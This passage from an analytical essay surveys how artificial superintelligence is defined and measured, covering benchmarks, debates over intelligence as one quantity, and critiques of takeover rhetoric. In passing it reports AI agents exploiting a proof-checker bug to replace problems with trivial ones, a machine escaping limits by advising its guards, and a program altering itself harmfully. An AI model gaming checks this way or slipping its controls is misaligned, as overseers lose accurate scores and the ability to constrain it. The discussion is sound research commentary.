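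Morris and colleagues expect an ASI to do some things that no human can do, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or talking with animals. They count doing these things as outperforming all humans by definition. That is logical, but people still need a way to tell whether the machine is really doing them. They can check a decoded thought by asking the person who had it, whereas a translation of what a whale meant is much harder to check.

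Some tasks are much harder to do than to check. Nobody can work out by hand which two 300-digit primes were multiplied to give a 600-digit number, but a laptop can confirm the answer in an instant. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) uses this asymmetry to build a test that can go beyond human ability. It asks for the pattern behind a sequence, which can be very hard to find but is easy to check. Each question's difficulty comes from how it is built, using a measure that combines a program's length with its running time, so nobody needs to have solved it first. Scores are in bits and have no upper limit. Across twelve AI models, harder questions went with worse results (correlation −0.79), and the models' scores agreed fairly well with an existing index of AI capabilities (correlation 0.76). This is good evidence that people can measure one ability beyond their own level, but finding patterns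 is a small part of human activity.

Many important answers cannot be checked quickly. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes accepting an answer if it survives criticism. Critics must identify specific errors, so a person can judge one limited claim at a time without following the whole argument. Whoever sets a question must also be able to answer it. The method makes good use of limited human understanding, but it is only as reliable as the critics. A wrong answer counts as correct if no critic can find the error, and this may become more common as the machines being tested become more capable than their critics.

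Genewein and colleagues say that measuring general ability beyond the human level is an unsolved problem. They argue that people handed an ASI would certainly not recognise it if they gave it only mundane tasks. They also admit that testing their own definition directly would be completely impractical. Employing 20,000 experts for ten years at $100,000 a year each would cost $20 billion for a single task, and the experts would have to forget everything they have learned since 2010, which is impossible.

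A test would be easier to run if it used a discovery that people have already made. Genewein and colleagues quote a suggestion by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, that a true test of ASI would be to give a system only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and see whether it arrived at general relativity. Graders would know the right answer, but developers would have to keep every trace of later physics out of the training data. Success would show only that the system could match one human's greatest achievement, which is well below the bar Genewein and colleagues set in their definition of ASI.

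They suggest that researchers develop several other approaches. Machines could compete with one another, as chess programs already do, in tests that need no human opponent and have no maximum score. AI systems could write tests that best separate strong machines from weak ones, or researchers could measure how well machines compress data. Each of these methods would rank machines against one another, but it is unclear how to combine the results into a measure of general ability. Researchers could also look for indirect signs such as rising economic productivity. But productivity depends on how widely people use a machine as well as on what it can do, and Morris and colleagues had deliberately separated the two.

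High scores may also come from cheating. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. People could recognise the cheating because they could compare the original problem with the substitute. If they could not understand the problem, a machine that had exploited a bug might get the same score as one that had surpassed every human expert.

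## The objection that intelligence is not a single quantity

All the definitions so far rank minds, which seems to assume that intelligence is one quantity that some minds have more of than others. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejects that assumption in *The AI Cargo Cult*. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept" (Kelly, 2017). If he is right, the idea of ASI fails whether or not anyone tries to build one. Philosophers have since developed the objection, and studies of human and machine test scores provide some evidence about it.

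### Kelly's missing ladder

Kelly asks whether anyone could rank eight animals, including a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, by intelligence. The animals clearly think in very different ways, but nobody has a measurement that could rank them. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is dim in most other respects. Kelly thinks the idea of a ladder of minds is left over from the picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. That picture is mistaken because every living species has the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind it.

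Kevin Kelly expects AI to bring new kinds of thinking that are different from ours but not above it, much as engineers inspired by birds ended up with propellers and fixed wings. *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the version of his essay on his website The Technium, lists about two dozen possible minds. They include a mind that can imagine a greater mind but can't make it and one that can make a greater mind but can't imagine it, and it is hard to say which of the two is smarter.

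Kelly also makes a more modest claim, that "no one entity will do all we do better". This prediction makes sense only if a machine could in principle do everything better than we do. Most people would call such a machine "smarter than humans", whether or not anyone can rank the intelligence of squirrels and octopuses, so the prediction gives a meaning to a phrase that Kelly calls meaningless.

Kelly supports the prediction with a rule from engineering that a design that does many things, such as a Swiss army knife, has to give up some performance at each. He adds that after 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. But the rule applies to designs of the same period and cost. A phone is a compromise between a camera, a map and a calculator, yet it does arithmetic far faster than any pocket calculator of the 1970s. A general machine could be worse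 than the specialised machines of its day and still be better than people at everything. It could also run those specialised machines itself, as people do. Kelly concedes that he could be wrong and that someone might discover a universal measure of intelligence.

### Strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider criticises the forecast that AI will climb from narrow skills to human level and then to superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) explain and extend her argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a machine whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. A "savant system" exceeds that standard in at least one ability and falls below it in others. She puts chatbots in this category because they far surpass us in some ways but have had trouble with tasks as basic as counting.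 Developers would have to make them worse at some things to turn them into strict AGI. AI may therefore never go through a human-like stage, and people waiting for one as a warning of superintelligence could be caught off guard.

Schneider's argument is compatible with a single scale. A machine could match a human's total with a different mix of abilities, just as two climbers can reach the three-quarter mark of a mountain by different paths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that the mountain has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Legg and Hutter's definition is very similar, but they weight the environments by simplicity to get one score, whereas Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider every weighting arbitrary.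 They argue that for any model that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, an equally plausible model gives a very different result. Legg and Hutter's formula is a precise example, because changing the reference machine can reverse its ranking of two agents.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours. It can be outwardly familiar, by acting as we do, or inwardly familiar, by using the same mechanisms. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, measures only outward familiarity in speech. They call AI a "strange" intelligence, one that combines superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within the same field.

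Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference but a program gives it the wrong label. Some critics took this as proof that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot see. People also make errors when they look at optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A single absurd mistake or a high IQ test score is therefore poor evidence of how generally intelligent a machine is.

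Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose giving up the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They think a machine better than us at virtually everything is much less likely than a savant system, though they do not argue that it is a contradiction. Their reason is that humans will probably stay ahead at something as long as machines have a different architecture. A different architecture does make uneven abilities likely, but even the machine's weakest abilities could be above our level. Chess programs choose their moves very differently from people and misjudge some positions that a good player understands, yet no human can beat the best of them.

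### The general factor in human test scores

Human test scores are the best evidence that intelligence might be one quantity. People with good verbal skills also tend to have good spatial skills, better memories and faster reactions on simple tasks. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that people's scores across a wide range of tests have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the pattern in 1904 and proposed that a single general factor, *g*, explains it.

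One way to look for such a factor is to find the weighted total of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between test-takers. If there are *n* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, this total captures a share of

(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

If 12 tests are unrelated, a single factor can account for only 1/12 of the variation in scores, or about 8%. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.45, the share rises to 5.95/12, or about 50%, and at a correlation of 0.8 it is about 82%. In studies of people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation, so a single number captures much of it but misses at least half.

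Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in humans. That view is hard to reconcile with correlations of nearly 0.5, at least for the skills that standard tests measure. But a general factor need not have a single cause. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary from *g* as a cause, such as the speed at which a brain processes information. Physics and chemistry exams both require algebra, so their scores would correlate even if general scientific ability did not exist. Many small overlaps of this kind could together produce a general factor.

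A population can also show a general factor without being highly intelligent. Researchers have found one in dogs and deer, and Ilić and Gignac point out that it appears at all levels of human ability. "General intelligence" in this sense describes how abilities vary together in a population, while most people use "AGI" to describe how capable a single machine is.

### A similar factor in language models

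Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in language models, the programs behind chatbots. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in the models' scores on 12 tests. Models with more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, tended to score higher on this factor, with diminishing returns.

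Later studies of newer models found even larger shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) had complete scores for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting.

| Study | Test-takers | Tests | Share of variation captured by one number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human studies | people | varies | 40–50% |
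| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer, 2023 to 2025 | 19 models | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, models since September 2024 only | 4 models | 4 | 64% |

The studies used somewhat different statistical methods, so small differences between these figures mean little. The research group Epoch AI found the same pattern in the correlations themselves, with a median of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories.

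Part of the factor reflects progress, because newer models tend to beat older ones at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the main factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. A similar adjustment in Zhu's study lowered it by about 15 percentage points. A large factor remains in both cases, but this may simply be because most models learn from much the same text and their developers aim at the same tests.

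There are also signs of further dimensions. Krakauer's 64% for recent models suggests that abilities are separating as some models specialise in reasoning, but four models are far too few to confirm this. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a smaller second component, of borderline statistical significance, that goes with being good at long tasks and bad at vision and mathematics. Zhu predicted models' scores on one test from their scores on the others. Three factors predicted slightly better than one, reducing the squared error by 0.037 on a scale where always guessing the average would give an error of about 1, but with some prediction methods the single factor did better. Earlier studies that Zhu reviews found one, three or eight factors, depending partly on the rule for when to stop counting.

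One number therefore summarises the differences between language models better than those between people, which is a problem for the view that intelligence has too many dimensions for one number to summarise. But the same number may not be able to compare models with people. Suppose three models score 40, 70 and 100 in mathematics and 10, 20 and 30 in judgement. The two abilities correlate perfectly, so a single number ranks the models without losing any information. A person who scores 60 in mathematics and 80 in judgement would rank between the first two models in mathematics but far above all three in judgement.

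### Near-perfect at mathematics, near chance at judging research

The most capable systems of late 2026 have profiles much like those of the models in this example. In September, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics test. Models do far worse at predicting which research experts will think worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong opinions. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human experts. With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by ten points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2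 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, so a machine with better judgement than theirs would also lose marks. That is unlikely to explain these results, because the machine would have to be right and the experts wrong in nearly half the cases where the experts felt most sure. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which used a different method, also found that models' judgement was weak. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI systems with the papers that human researchers in the same areas went on to write. Experts rated proposals and papers without knowing which were which, and they rated the proposals that matched no human paper lowest, which suggests that these were not good ideas everyone had missed. The systems were better at finding the directions a field was pursuing than at turning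 them into concrete approaches.

A low score can also result from the test's set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the same model on a set of unfamiliar interactive environments. With the standard software, which let it carry forward only notes that it chose to keep, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. With software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, it scored 99.9%. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human tested. Someone who saw only the first result might have thought the model was weak at this kind of task.

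Other weaknesses show up in ordinary use. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", because it solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, but it fits Schneider's description of a savant system well.

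Studies of the general factor are likely to miss this unevenness, because the tests on which machines differ most from people are those on which nearly every model scores close to 100% or close to chance. Such tests can't reveal differences between models, so they contribute almost nothing to a factor.

### Dominance

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, called his arguments unconvincing. The best reason to agree is that superintelligence can be defined without a single scale. A machine dominates humans if it is at least as good as they are at every ability and better at one or more. For example, if humans score 50 out of 100 on each of three abilities, a machine dominates them if it scores at least 50 on all three and more than 50 on at least one.

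| | First ability | Second ability | Third ability | Average | Dominates humans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | – |
| System A | 90 | 80 | 60 | 76.7 | yes |
| System B | 99 | 99 | 40 | 79.3 | no |

System B has the higher average, but it does not dominate humans because it is worse than they are at the third ability.

Dominance avoids Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that all weightings are arbitrary, because it does not require anyone to decide how many points of mathematics equal a point of persuasion. A is ahead of humans on every weighted average, as long as no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The order of A and B does depend on the weights. B is ahead if all three abilities count equally, but A leads by 72.5 to 69.5 if the third counts double.

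One system dominates another if it is better at every ability, and by this standard most pairs of systems cannot be ranked. Such pairs become more common as the list of abilities grows. If *k* abilities vary independently, the probability that one of two randomly chosen systems dominates the other is 2^(1−*k*), which is 1 in 4 for three abilities and 1 in 512 for ten.

Correlations between abilities make dominance much more likely. If ten abilities follow bell curves and any two have a correlation of 0.5, roughly as in human tests, one system beats the other on all ten in about 18% of pairs of systems. With a correlation of 0.8, which is close to the average in Zhu's data, the figure is about 46%. A strong general factor is therefore useful even to people who reject a single scale, because it makes dominance more common. But these figures compare models with one another, and a model can still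 be better than humans at some abilities and worse at others.

Strict dominance is also too demanding. Humans do not dominate squirrels, because squirrels are better at remembering where they buried acorns. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, so a usable definition has to limit the list of abilities or permit some exceptions. Bostrom's "virtually all domains of interest" does both, but deciding which exceptions matter means choosing weights. Dominance can also be too easy to achieve, since a machine with scores of 51, 50 and 50 would dominate humans, but nobody would call it a superintelligence. Requiring a lead of at least 20 points in every ability would exclude that machine, but it would also exclude A, which leads by only 10 in the third.

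A compromise is to rank one system above another only if it scores higher under every weighting people find reasonable. B falls behind humans only if the third ability, its one weakness, counts for more than 83% of the total. Anyone who gives no ability more than half the weight must rank B well above humans. This is presumably why we think we are smarter than squirrels, since hardly anybody would give memory for acorns most of the weight. The compromise leaves some systems unranked, but far fewer than strict dominance does, and it is enough to give "smarter than humans" a meaning.

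### Two senses of intelligence

In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon find a different ambiguity. The usual argument that superintelligence threatens humanity has two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control of it. The second, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a superintelligence might care only about making paperclips.

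Müller and Cannon argue that these premises rely on different kinds of intelligence. The first requires general intelligence, the kind humans have, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. The second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. A machine with general intelligence might reconsider making paperclips, whereas one with only instrumental intelligence might never surpass us in general. The argument is invalid if "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, and if it doesn't, they argue, at least one premise is false. They still think that a badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very serious damage.

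One reply is to use the instrumental sense in both premises. When Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis, he explains intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly define superintelligence by prediction and steering. A machine far better than any human at these skills could outmanoeuvre people without ever assessing whether its goal was worthwhile. Defenders of this reply have to show that instrumental skill extends to designing machines, persuading people and handling unforeseen situations. It probably does, because looking at a problem in a new way is often the best means of solving it.

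Another reply accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals but denies that reflection would make those goals good. A machine can only examine a goal by standards it already has, and it might find nothing wrong with making paperclips. Similarly, a person can write an excellent exam paper on ethics and then cheat on their taxes. To answer this, Müller and Cannon need the further premise that good enough reflection changes what a mind wants and makes it safer for us. Some philosophers believe that anyone who truly understands a moral reason will be moved by it. The disagreement is then about ethics and motivation, and both sides can use the same concept of superintelligence.

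The ambiguity affects definitions of ASI. If "general intellectual ability" includes judging which goals are worth having, a brilliant machine whose only goal is to make paperclips may not qualify as superintelligent. Bostrom's 1998 definition required wisdom, so it might have excluded such a machine, but his 2014 definition does not.

### Power instead of intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, matters more than intelligence for assessing AI's effects on the world. Like Bryson, they suggest that technology has in a sense already made people superintelligent compared with their distant ancestors. They expect AI to extend human abilities in the same way, so they compare machines with people who have good tools rather than with unaided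 people. They think there are few important tasks at which AI will far outperform such people, as it has in chess. For example, they predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

Talking about power has a practical advantage because nobody knows how to cap a machine's intelligence at a chosen level. Its owner can, however, control its power by restricting which accounts it may use, limiting its spending and requiring a person's approval for certain actions. Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to concentrate on such controls.

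But power is no more a single quantity than intelligence is. A billionaire, a general and a popular preacher all have a lot of it, with no obvious way to rank them. People also can't ignore a machine's intelligence once they have limited its power, because how well the limits hold depends partly on how good the machine is at getting around them. Vinge made this point with his prisoner, who escapes by giving the guards helpful advice.

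Kapoor and Narayanan updated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence.

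They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. The results on FrontierMath and TASTE fit this description. A computer can check a mathematical answer immediately, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts, whereas it may take years to find out whether a research proposal was good. If that is the cause, machines will keep extending their lead over people on tasks that are easy to check, and may stay behind them for some time at work that depends on judgement.

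## Gill's 2016 editorial on superintelligence and rhetoric

Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to focus on what people allow machines to do, however intelligent the machines become. Karamjit Gill, the editor of the journal *AI & Society*, had shifted the focus in a similar way nine years earlier, in his editorial *Artificial super intelligence* (Gill, 2016). Gill never says in the text that superintelligence is only talk, though the subtitle, "beyond rhetoric", sounds like that accusation. Some of what he wrote suggests the opposite.

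### From machine takeover to what it is to be human

A Cambridge symposium on how technology might displace white-collar workers prompted the editorial. Gill begins with questions from the symposium that he says "the new wave of artificial super intelligence" raises: what would happen to work, the economy and the state if machines replaced people, and whether anyone can regulate a digital economy. He then asks whether a machine should ever turn off life support. He does not define superintelligence, and he uses the phrase interchangeably with "the AI machine". One of his examples is Google's self-driving car, which would not be superintelligent by Good's definition or Bostrom's. Nearly all of his questions would still make sense if "automation" replaced "artificial super intelligence" in his opening sentence.

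More than half of the editorial introduces the other articles in the issue, on subjects as far apart as Finnish science parks and ancient Persian architecture. The pages on AI move away from machine takeover in this order:

1. Gill describes Bostrom's fear that self-improving machines could enslave or destroy humanity, and his suggestion that the right values might keep them friendly.
2. He cites *Is Artificial Intelligence Really an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (Geist, 2015), a hostile review of Bostrom's book, for the view that superintelligence has limits but AI could still be very dangerous by "amplifying human stupidity".
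3. He cites Seth Baum and Bruce Tonn, who think people could deal with most catastrophic threats through actions that appeal to what they already care about.
4. After a paragraph on the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects with networked computers inside them, he says that the challenge "central" to designing these systems is what it is to be human.
5. He quotes an article by R. Boyd on the website TechCrunch, which holds that the main issue of this century "is not machines taking over" but finding the right balance between humans and automation.
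6. He closes by asking whether we can trust machine learning that we don't understand, what an intelligent AI agent is, what intelligence is, and once more what it is to be human.

Gill doesn't argue that a takeover is impossible or even unlikely. He asks a different question instead. The quotation from Boyd comes closest to dismissing the concern, but how much a takeover matters depends partly on how likely it is, and Gill gives no reason to think it unlikely.

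We might be able to recognise more intelligence than our own without knowing what intelligence is, just as people ranked things from cold to hot long before they knew what heat was. His closing questions therefore need not undermine the concept of superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) answers a similar objection from the critic Fearon, who asks how anyone can define something that we cannot yet conceive of. It replies that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare is a real risk. This shows that a thing can be dangerous before anyone understands it, although viruses, unlike superintelligence, already existed.

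### The one use of "rhetoric"

Gill uses the word "rhetoric" once in the body of the editorial, about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Drawing on an article by Will Knight in *MIT Technology Review*, he writes that artificial neural networks "cannot compute at the speed or accuracy that our brains do". He calls the development of faster artificial neurons one of machine learning's "most intractable limits".

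This remark has not held up. A month after the editorial appeared, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that relied on deep neural networks, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The models that now get nearly full marks on FrontierMath are also neural networks. Speed was an odd limit to choose even in 2016, because a computer chip of the time took billions of steps a second, while a brain cell rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second.

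The subtitle may not mean that superintelligence is mere rhetoric either. Geist writes that Elon Musk proved his concern about AI "went beyond mere rhetoric" by giving $10 million for research on keeping it beneficial. If Gill meant the phrase the same way, he was urging people to stop talking about the dangers and start dealing with them. The text fits this reading at least as well as the dismissive one. Gill writes that artificial general intelligence and several other new technologies "pose existential risks for human societies", and he wants regulation even if no breakthrough seems imminent. He also introduces an article, co-written by Bostrom, on how competition between AI teams could lead to disaster.

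Gill's account of Bostrom repeats the opening paragraph of Geist's review almost word for word. Gill does not list Bostrom's book in his references, though he does in those of his 2017 editorial, *Uncommon voices of AI*. The editorial's most apocalyptic sentence, which claims that machines could "effortlessly enslave or destroy" us, is therefore in the words of Geist, a sceptic. This matters if the editorial is used as evidence that believers in superintelligence talk in apocalyptic terms.

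### Geist's argument

Geist, a historian then at Stanford University, argues against superintelligence, but Gill leaves the argument out. Geist says, based on the history of AI, that superintelligence is "a practical impossibility", though he accepts that human-level AI is possible and does not call the concept of superintelligence contradictory.

In the late 1950s, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell built the General Problem Solver, a program that could solve any fully specified puzzle if it had enough computing power. It was bad at practical problems because these are rarely fully specified. By the 1970s, AI researchers had concluded that a program's power came from its knowledge, and that almost any method of reasoning would do. Geist infers that a machine could not become superintelligent by refining how it reasons. Adding knowledge can also make a program much slower. By the end of the 1980s,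 researchers had proved that answering a question from even a simple store of knowledge can take exponentially long in the worst case. If every extra fact doubled the time, a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more facts.

These results are a serious obstacle to a machine that never makes mistakes in reasoning, but a superintelligence doesn't have to reason perfectly. Geist himself points out that people rely on fallible rules of thumb because exact methods take too long. A machine with much better rules of thumb than ours could still far surpass us.

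He also ridicules a scenario in which a superintelligence works out how proteins fold, persuades someone to mix a few that arrive by post, and so creates deadly nanotechnology. In his view, genius can't replace years of failed experiments. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since achieved one part of that scenario, predicting the shapes of proteins better than any human can, but it learned from a huge collection of shapes that laboratories had found by experiment. Geist was right about the importance of knowledge but seems to have underestimated how much a machine could do with it.

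Geist's most interesting case is EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that could invent new concepts and new rules for inventing rules. In 1981 it designed a fleet for a national tournament of a space-battle game. Experienced players laughed at the fleet and then lost to it. The organisers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit, because most of the program's ideas were stupid and it could not identify them. It also altered itself in harmful ways until he limited its ability to do so. Geist concludes that a machine that keeps reinventing its concepts will eventually change what its goals mean, so friendly values would not last. If he is right, Bostrom's remedy fails, which would make a superintelligence more dangerous without making it any less possible.

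Gill draws mainly on the end of Geist's review, a reply to Bostrom, where Geist argues that AI can threaten our survival without being smarter than we are, by making the technologies behind older threats "faster, cheaper, and more deadly". His example is a drone that hunts submarines. Submarines with nuclear missiles deter an attack because an enemy can't find them all, so a country that feared losing its submarines might be tempted to strike first.

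This argument has held up well, and people who worry about superintelligence accept it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could cause human extinction without reaching human level, and *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) examines how existing systems could worsen other existential risks. But the danger of weaker machines is not evidence that stronger ones are impossible or safe.

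Gill's summary also alters Geist's meaning slightly. Geist writes of "our survival", but Gill writes of the survival of "existing societal structures", whose loss would be less serious. Gill repeats Geist's remark that machines able to carry out elaborate plans without self-awareness could be more dangerous than machines with human-like minds. In the editorial this looks like part of a reply to Bostrom, but in the review Geist is agreeing with Bostrom that a machine need not be conscious to be a threat.

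### Human–machine symbiosis

The journal's history helps explain the move away from takeover. Gill writes that *AI & Society* has its roots in "human–machine symbiosis", an approach in which people and machines contribute different strengths to the same work. *Strange affair of man with the machine* (Gill, 2020), a tribute to the journal's founding chairman Mike Cooley, quotes a poem by Cooley in which people begin as "participants" in technology and become its "victims". In *Machine theology or artificial sainthood!*, Gill (2024) recalls the worry in the 1980s that "judgment" would give way to "calculation". That can happen even with quite unintelligent machines, if people defer to them.

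Boyd's example of symbiosis is the F-35 fighter aircraft, whose pilot wears a helmet linked to sensors around the plane and can in effect see through the plane. Together, pilot and plane can do things that neither could do alone. On this approach, as for Narayanan and Kapoor, a machine should be compared with a person who is using a machine.

However, the approach assumes that the person adds something, which researchers can test by comparing the pair with the machine alone. If the person made virtually no difference, the machine would have reached what Genewein and colleagues call "human obsolescence", and performance would no longer be a reason to keep people involved. There might still be other reasons. For example, whether a machine should turn off life support depends partly on who has the right to decide, which a test of ability cannot settle.

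### Gill's later editorials

Gill later came closer to a charge of rhetoric. In *Artificial intelligence*, Gill (2018) writes of "tech prophets" and the "digital sermon of the intelligent machine", and claims that language makes people obey when he accuses Silicon Valley of spreading a story that "legitimizes the authority of a giant data flow system". The story is "Dataism", the historian Yuval Noah Harari's name for a faith in data and algorithms. Superintelligence comes up only briefly, as the fear that computers will enslave us. Gill also criticises customer service ("the Computer Says NO") and forecasting models so impressive that managers forget to use them wisely.

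In *Seeing beyond the lens of Platonic Embodiment*, Gill (2023) quotes the columnist John Naughton, who describes a technology industry "mesmerised" by building something it believes might threaten humanity, while asking governments to regulate it. Naughton also objects to calling language models "AI", because he thinks they are intelligent only under an impoverished idea of intelligence. In 2024, Gill used the work of Mihai Nadin to make a similar point. Nadin thinks deep learning is only "extremely effective data processing", and that a program's win at chess leaves out the most important part, which is that people created the game.

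These are objections to the word "intelligence", so they count against "artificial intelligence" as much as against "superintelligence". They are also about how machines work, while most definitions of ASI are about results. Good's definition covers Nadin's example, because inventing games is an intellectual activity and an ultraintelligent machine would have to be far better at it than humans are.

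### Evidence for a charge of rhetoric

The only possible example in Gill's 2016 editorial of someone using "superintelligence" mainly to persuade or impress is his own opening sentence, where "automation" would have worked as well.

To support the charge, a critic would need to collect real uses, chosen by a rule fixed in advance so that the sample isn't just the most lurid ones. They could then compare what the same people tell investors or the public with what they tell colleagues, and check whether a plainer word would have made the same claim. Researchers have done parts of this for AI in general. *The AI doctor will see you now* traces how newspapers have described AI over several decades. For the 2000s, the researchers found 82 articles in three newspapers and analysed four, including one about a robot "keeping an eye on patients". Four articles are too few to show how common such language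 was.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning and counts them. On the pessimistic side, six speakers argued that complacency and denial delay work on safety, and only one argued that talk of a superintelligent uprising obscures present harms. The counts do not show whether these arguments are right or why the speakers make them.

Evidence that superintelligence is unlikely would not support the charge of rhetoric either. Wilks (2017), in *Will There Be Superintelligence and Would It Hate Us?*, is blunter than Gill and calls superintelligence an "unsubstantiated hypothesis" that belongs more to science fiction than to AI. Even if Wilks is right, Bostrom could sincerely believe what he wrote. Later criticism, such as Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, at least proposes a motive by tying the word to corporate power.

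### Whether takeover is a distraction

The order of points in Gill's editorial suggests that takeover is the wrong thing to worry about, and Geist calls superintelligence "mostly a distraction" from real problems. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this distraction argument and find little support for it. Attention is not always fixed, and politicians have continued to deal with present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but Newsom's decisions are on the public record.

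They also examine an argument close to Geist's, that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings, so we can correct those failings and forget about superintelligence. This advice is empty if every technological disaster counts as a human failing. If only some do, we may have to study AI takeover to find out which failings matter.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the catastrophic headlines made participants more afraid of catastrophe, but participants remained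 much more worried about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses. This is good evidence about individual readers, but, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Regulators have limited staff, so assigning people to one risk leaves fewer for another.

Baum and Tonn's suggestion, which Gill reports with apparent approval, helps with part of this problem. If a measure works against both kinds of danger, as outside testing of new models might, nobody has to choose between them. Other measures require people to set priorities, and experts disagree about those. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three kinds of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only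 26.8% of lists, and disinformation appeared on 22.1%.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that the competition extends beyond AI, because doubts about a speculative threat also strengthen the case for spending on poverty, global health or climate change. Researchers can study both takeover and present harms, but how much to spend on each depends on how likely a takeover is, which Gill's editorial does not discuss.

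## How AI companies use the word

AI companies have published many examples that critics can cite when they call "superintelligence" rhetoric. In 2023 OpenAI used the word for future systems far more capable than anything it sold. By October 2026 it was the name of a SpaceX division that rents out computers. Hardly any company has explained how people would recognise a superintelligence.

### OpenAI in 2023

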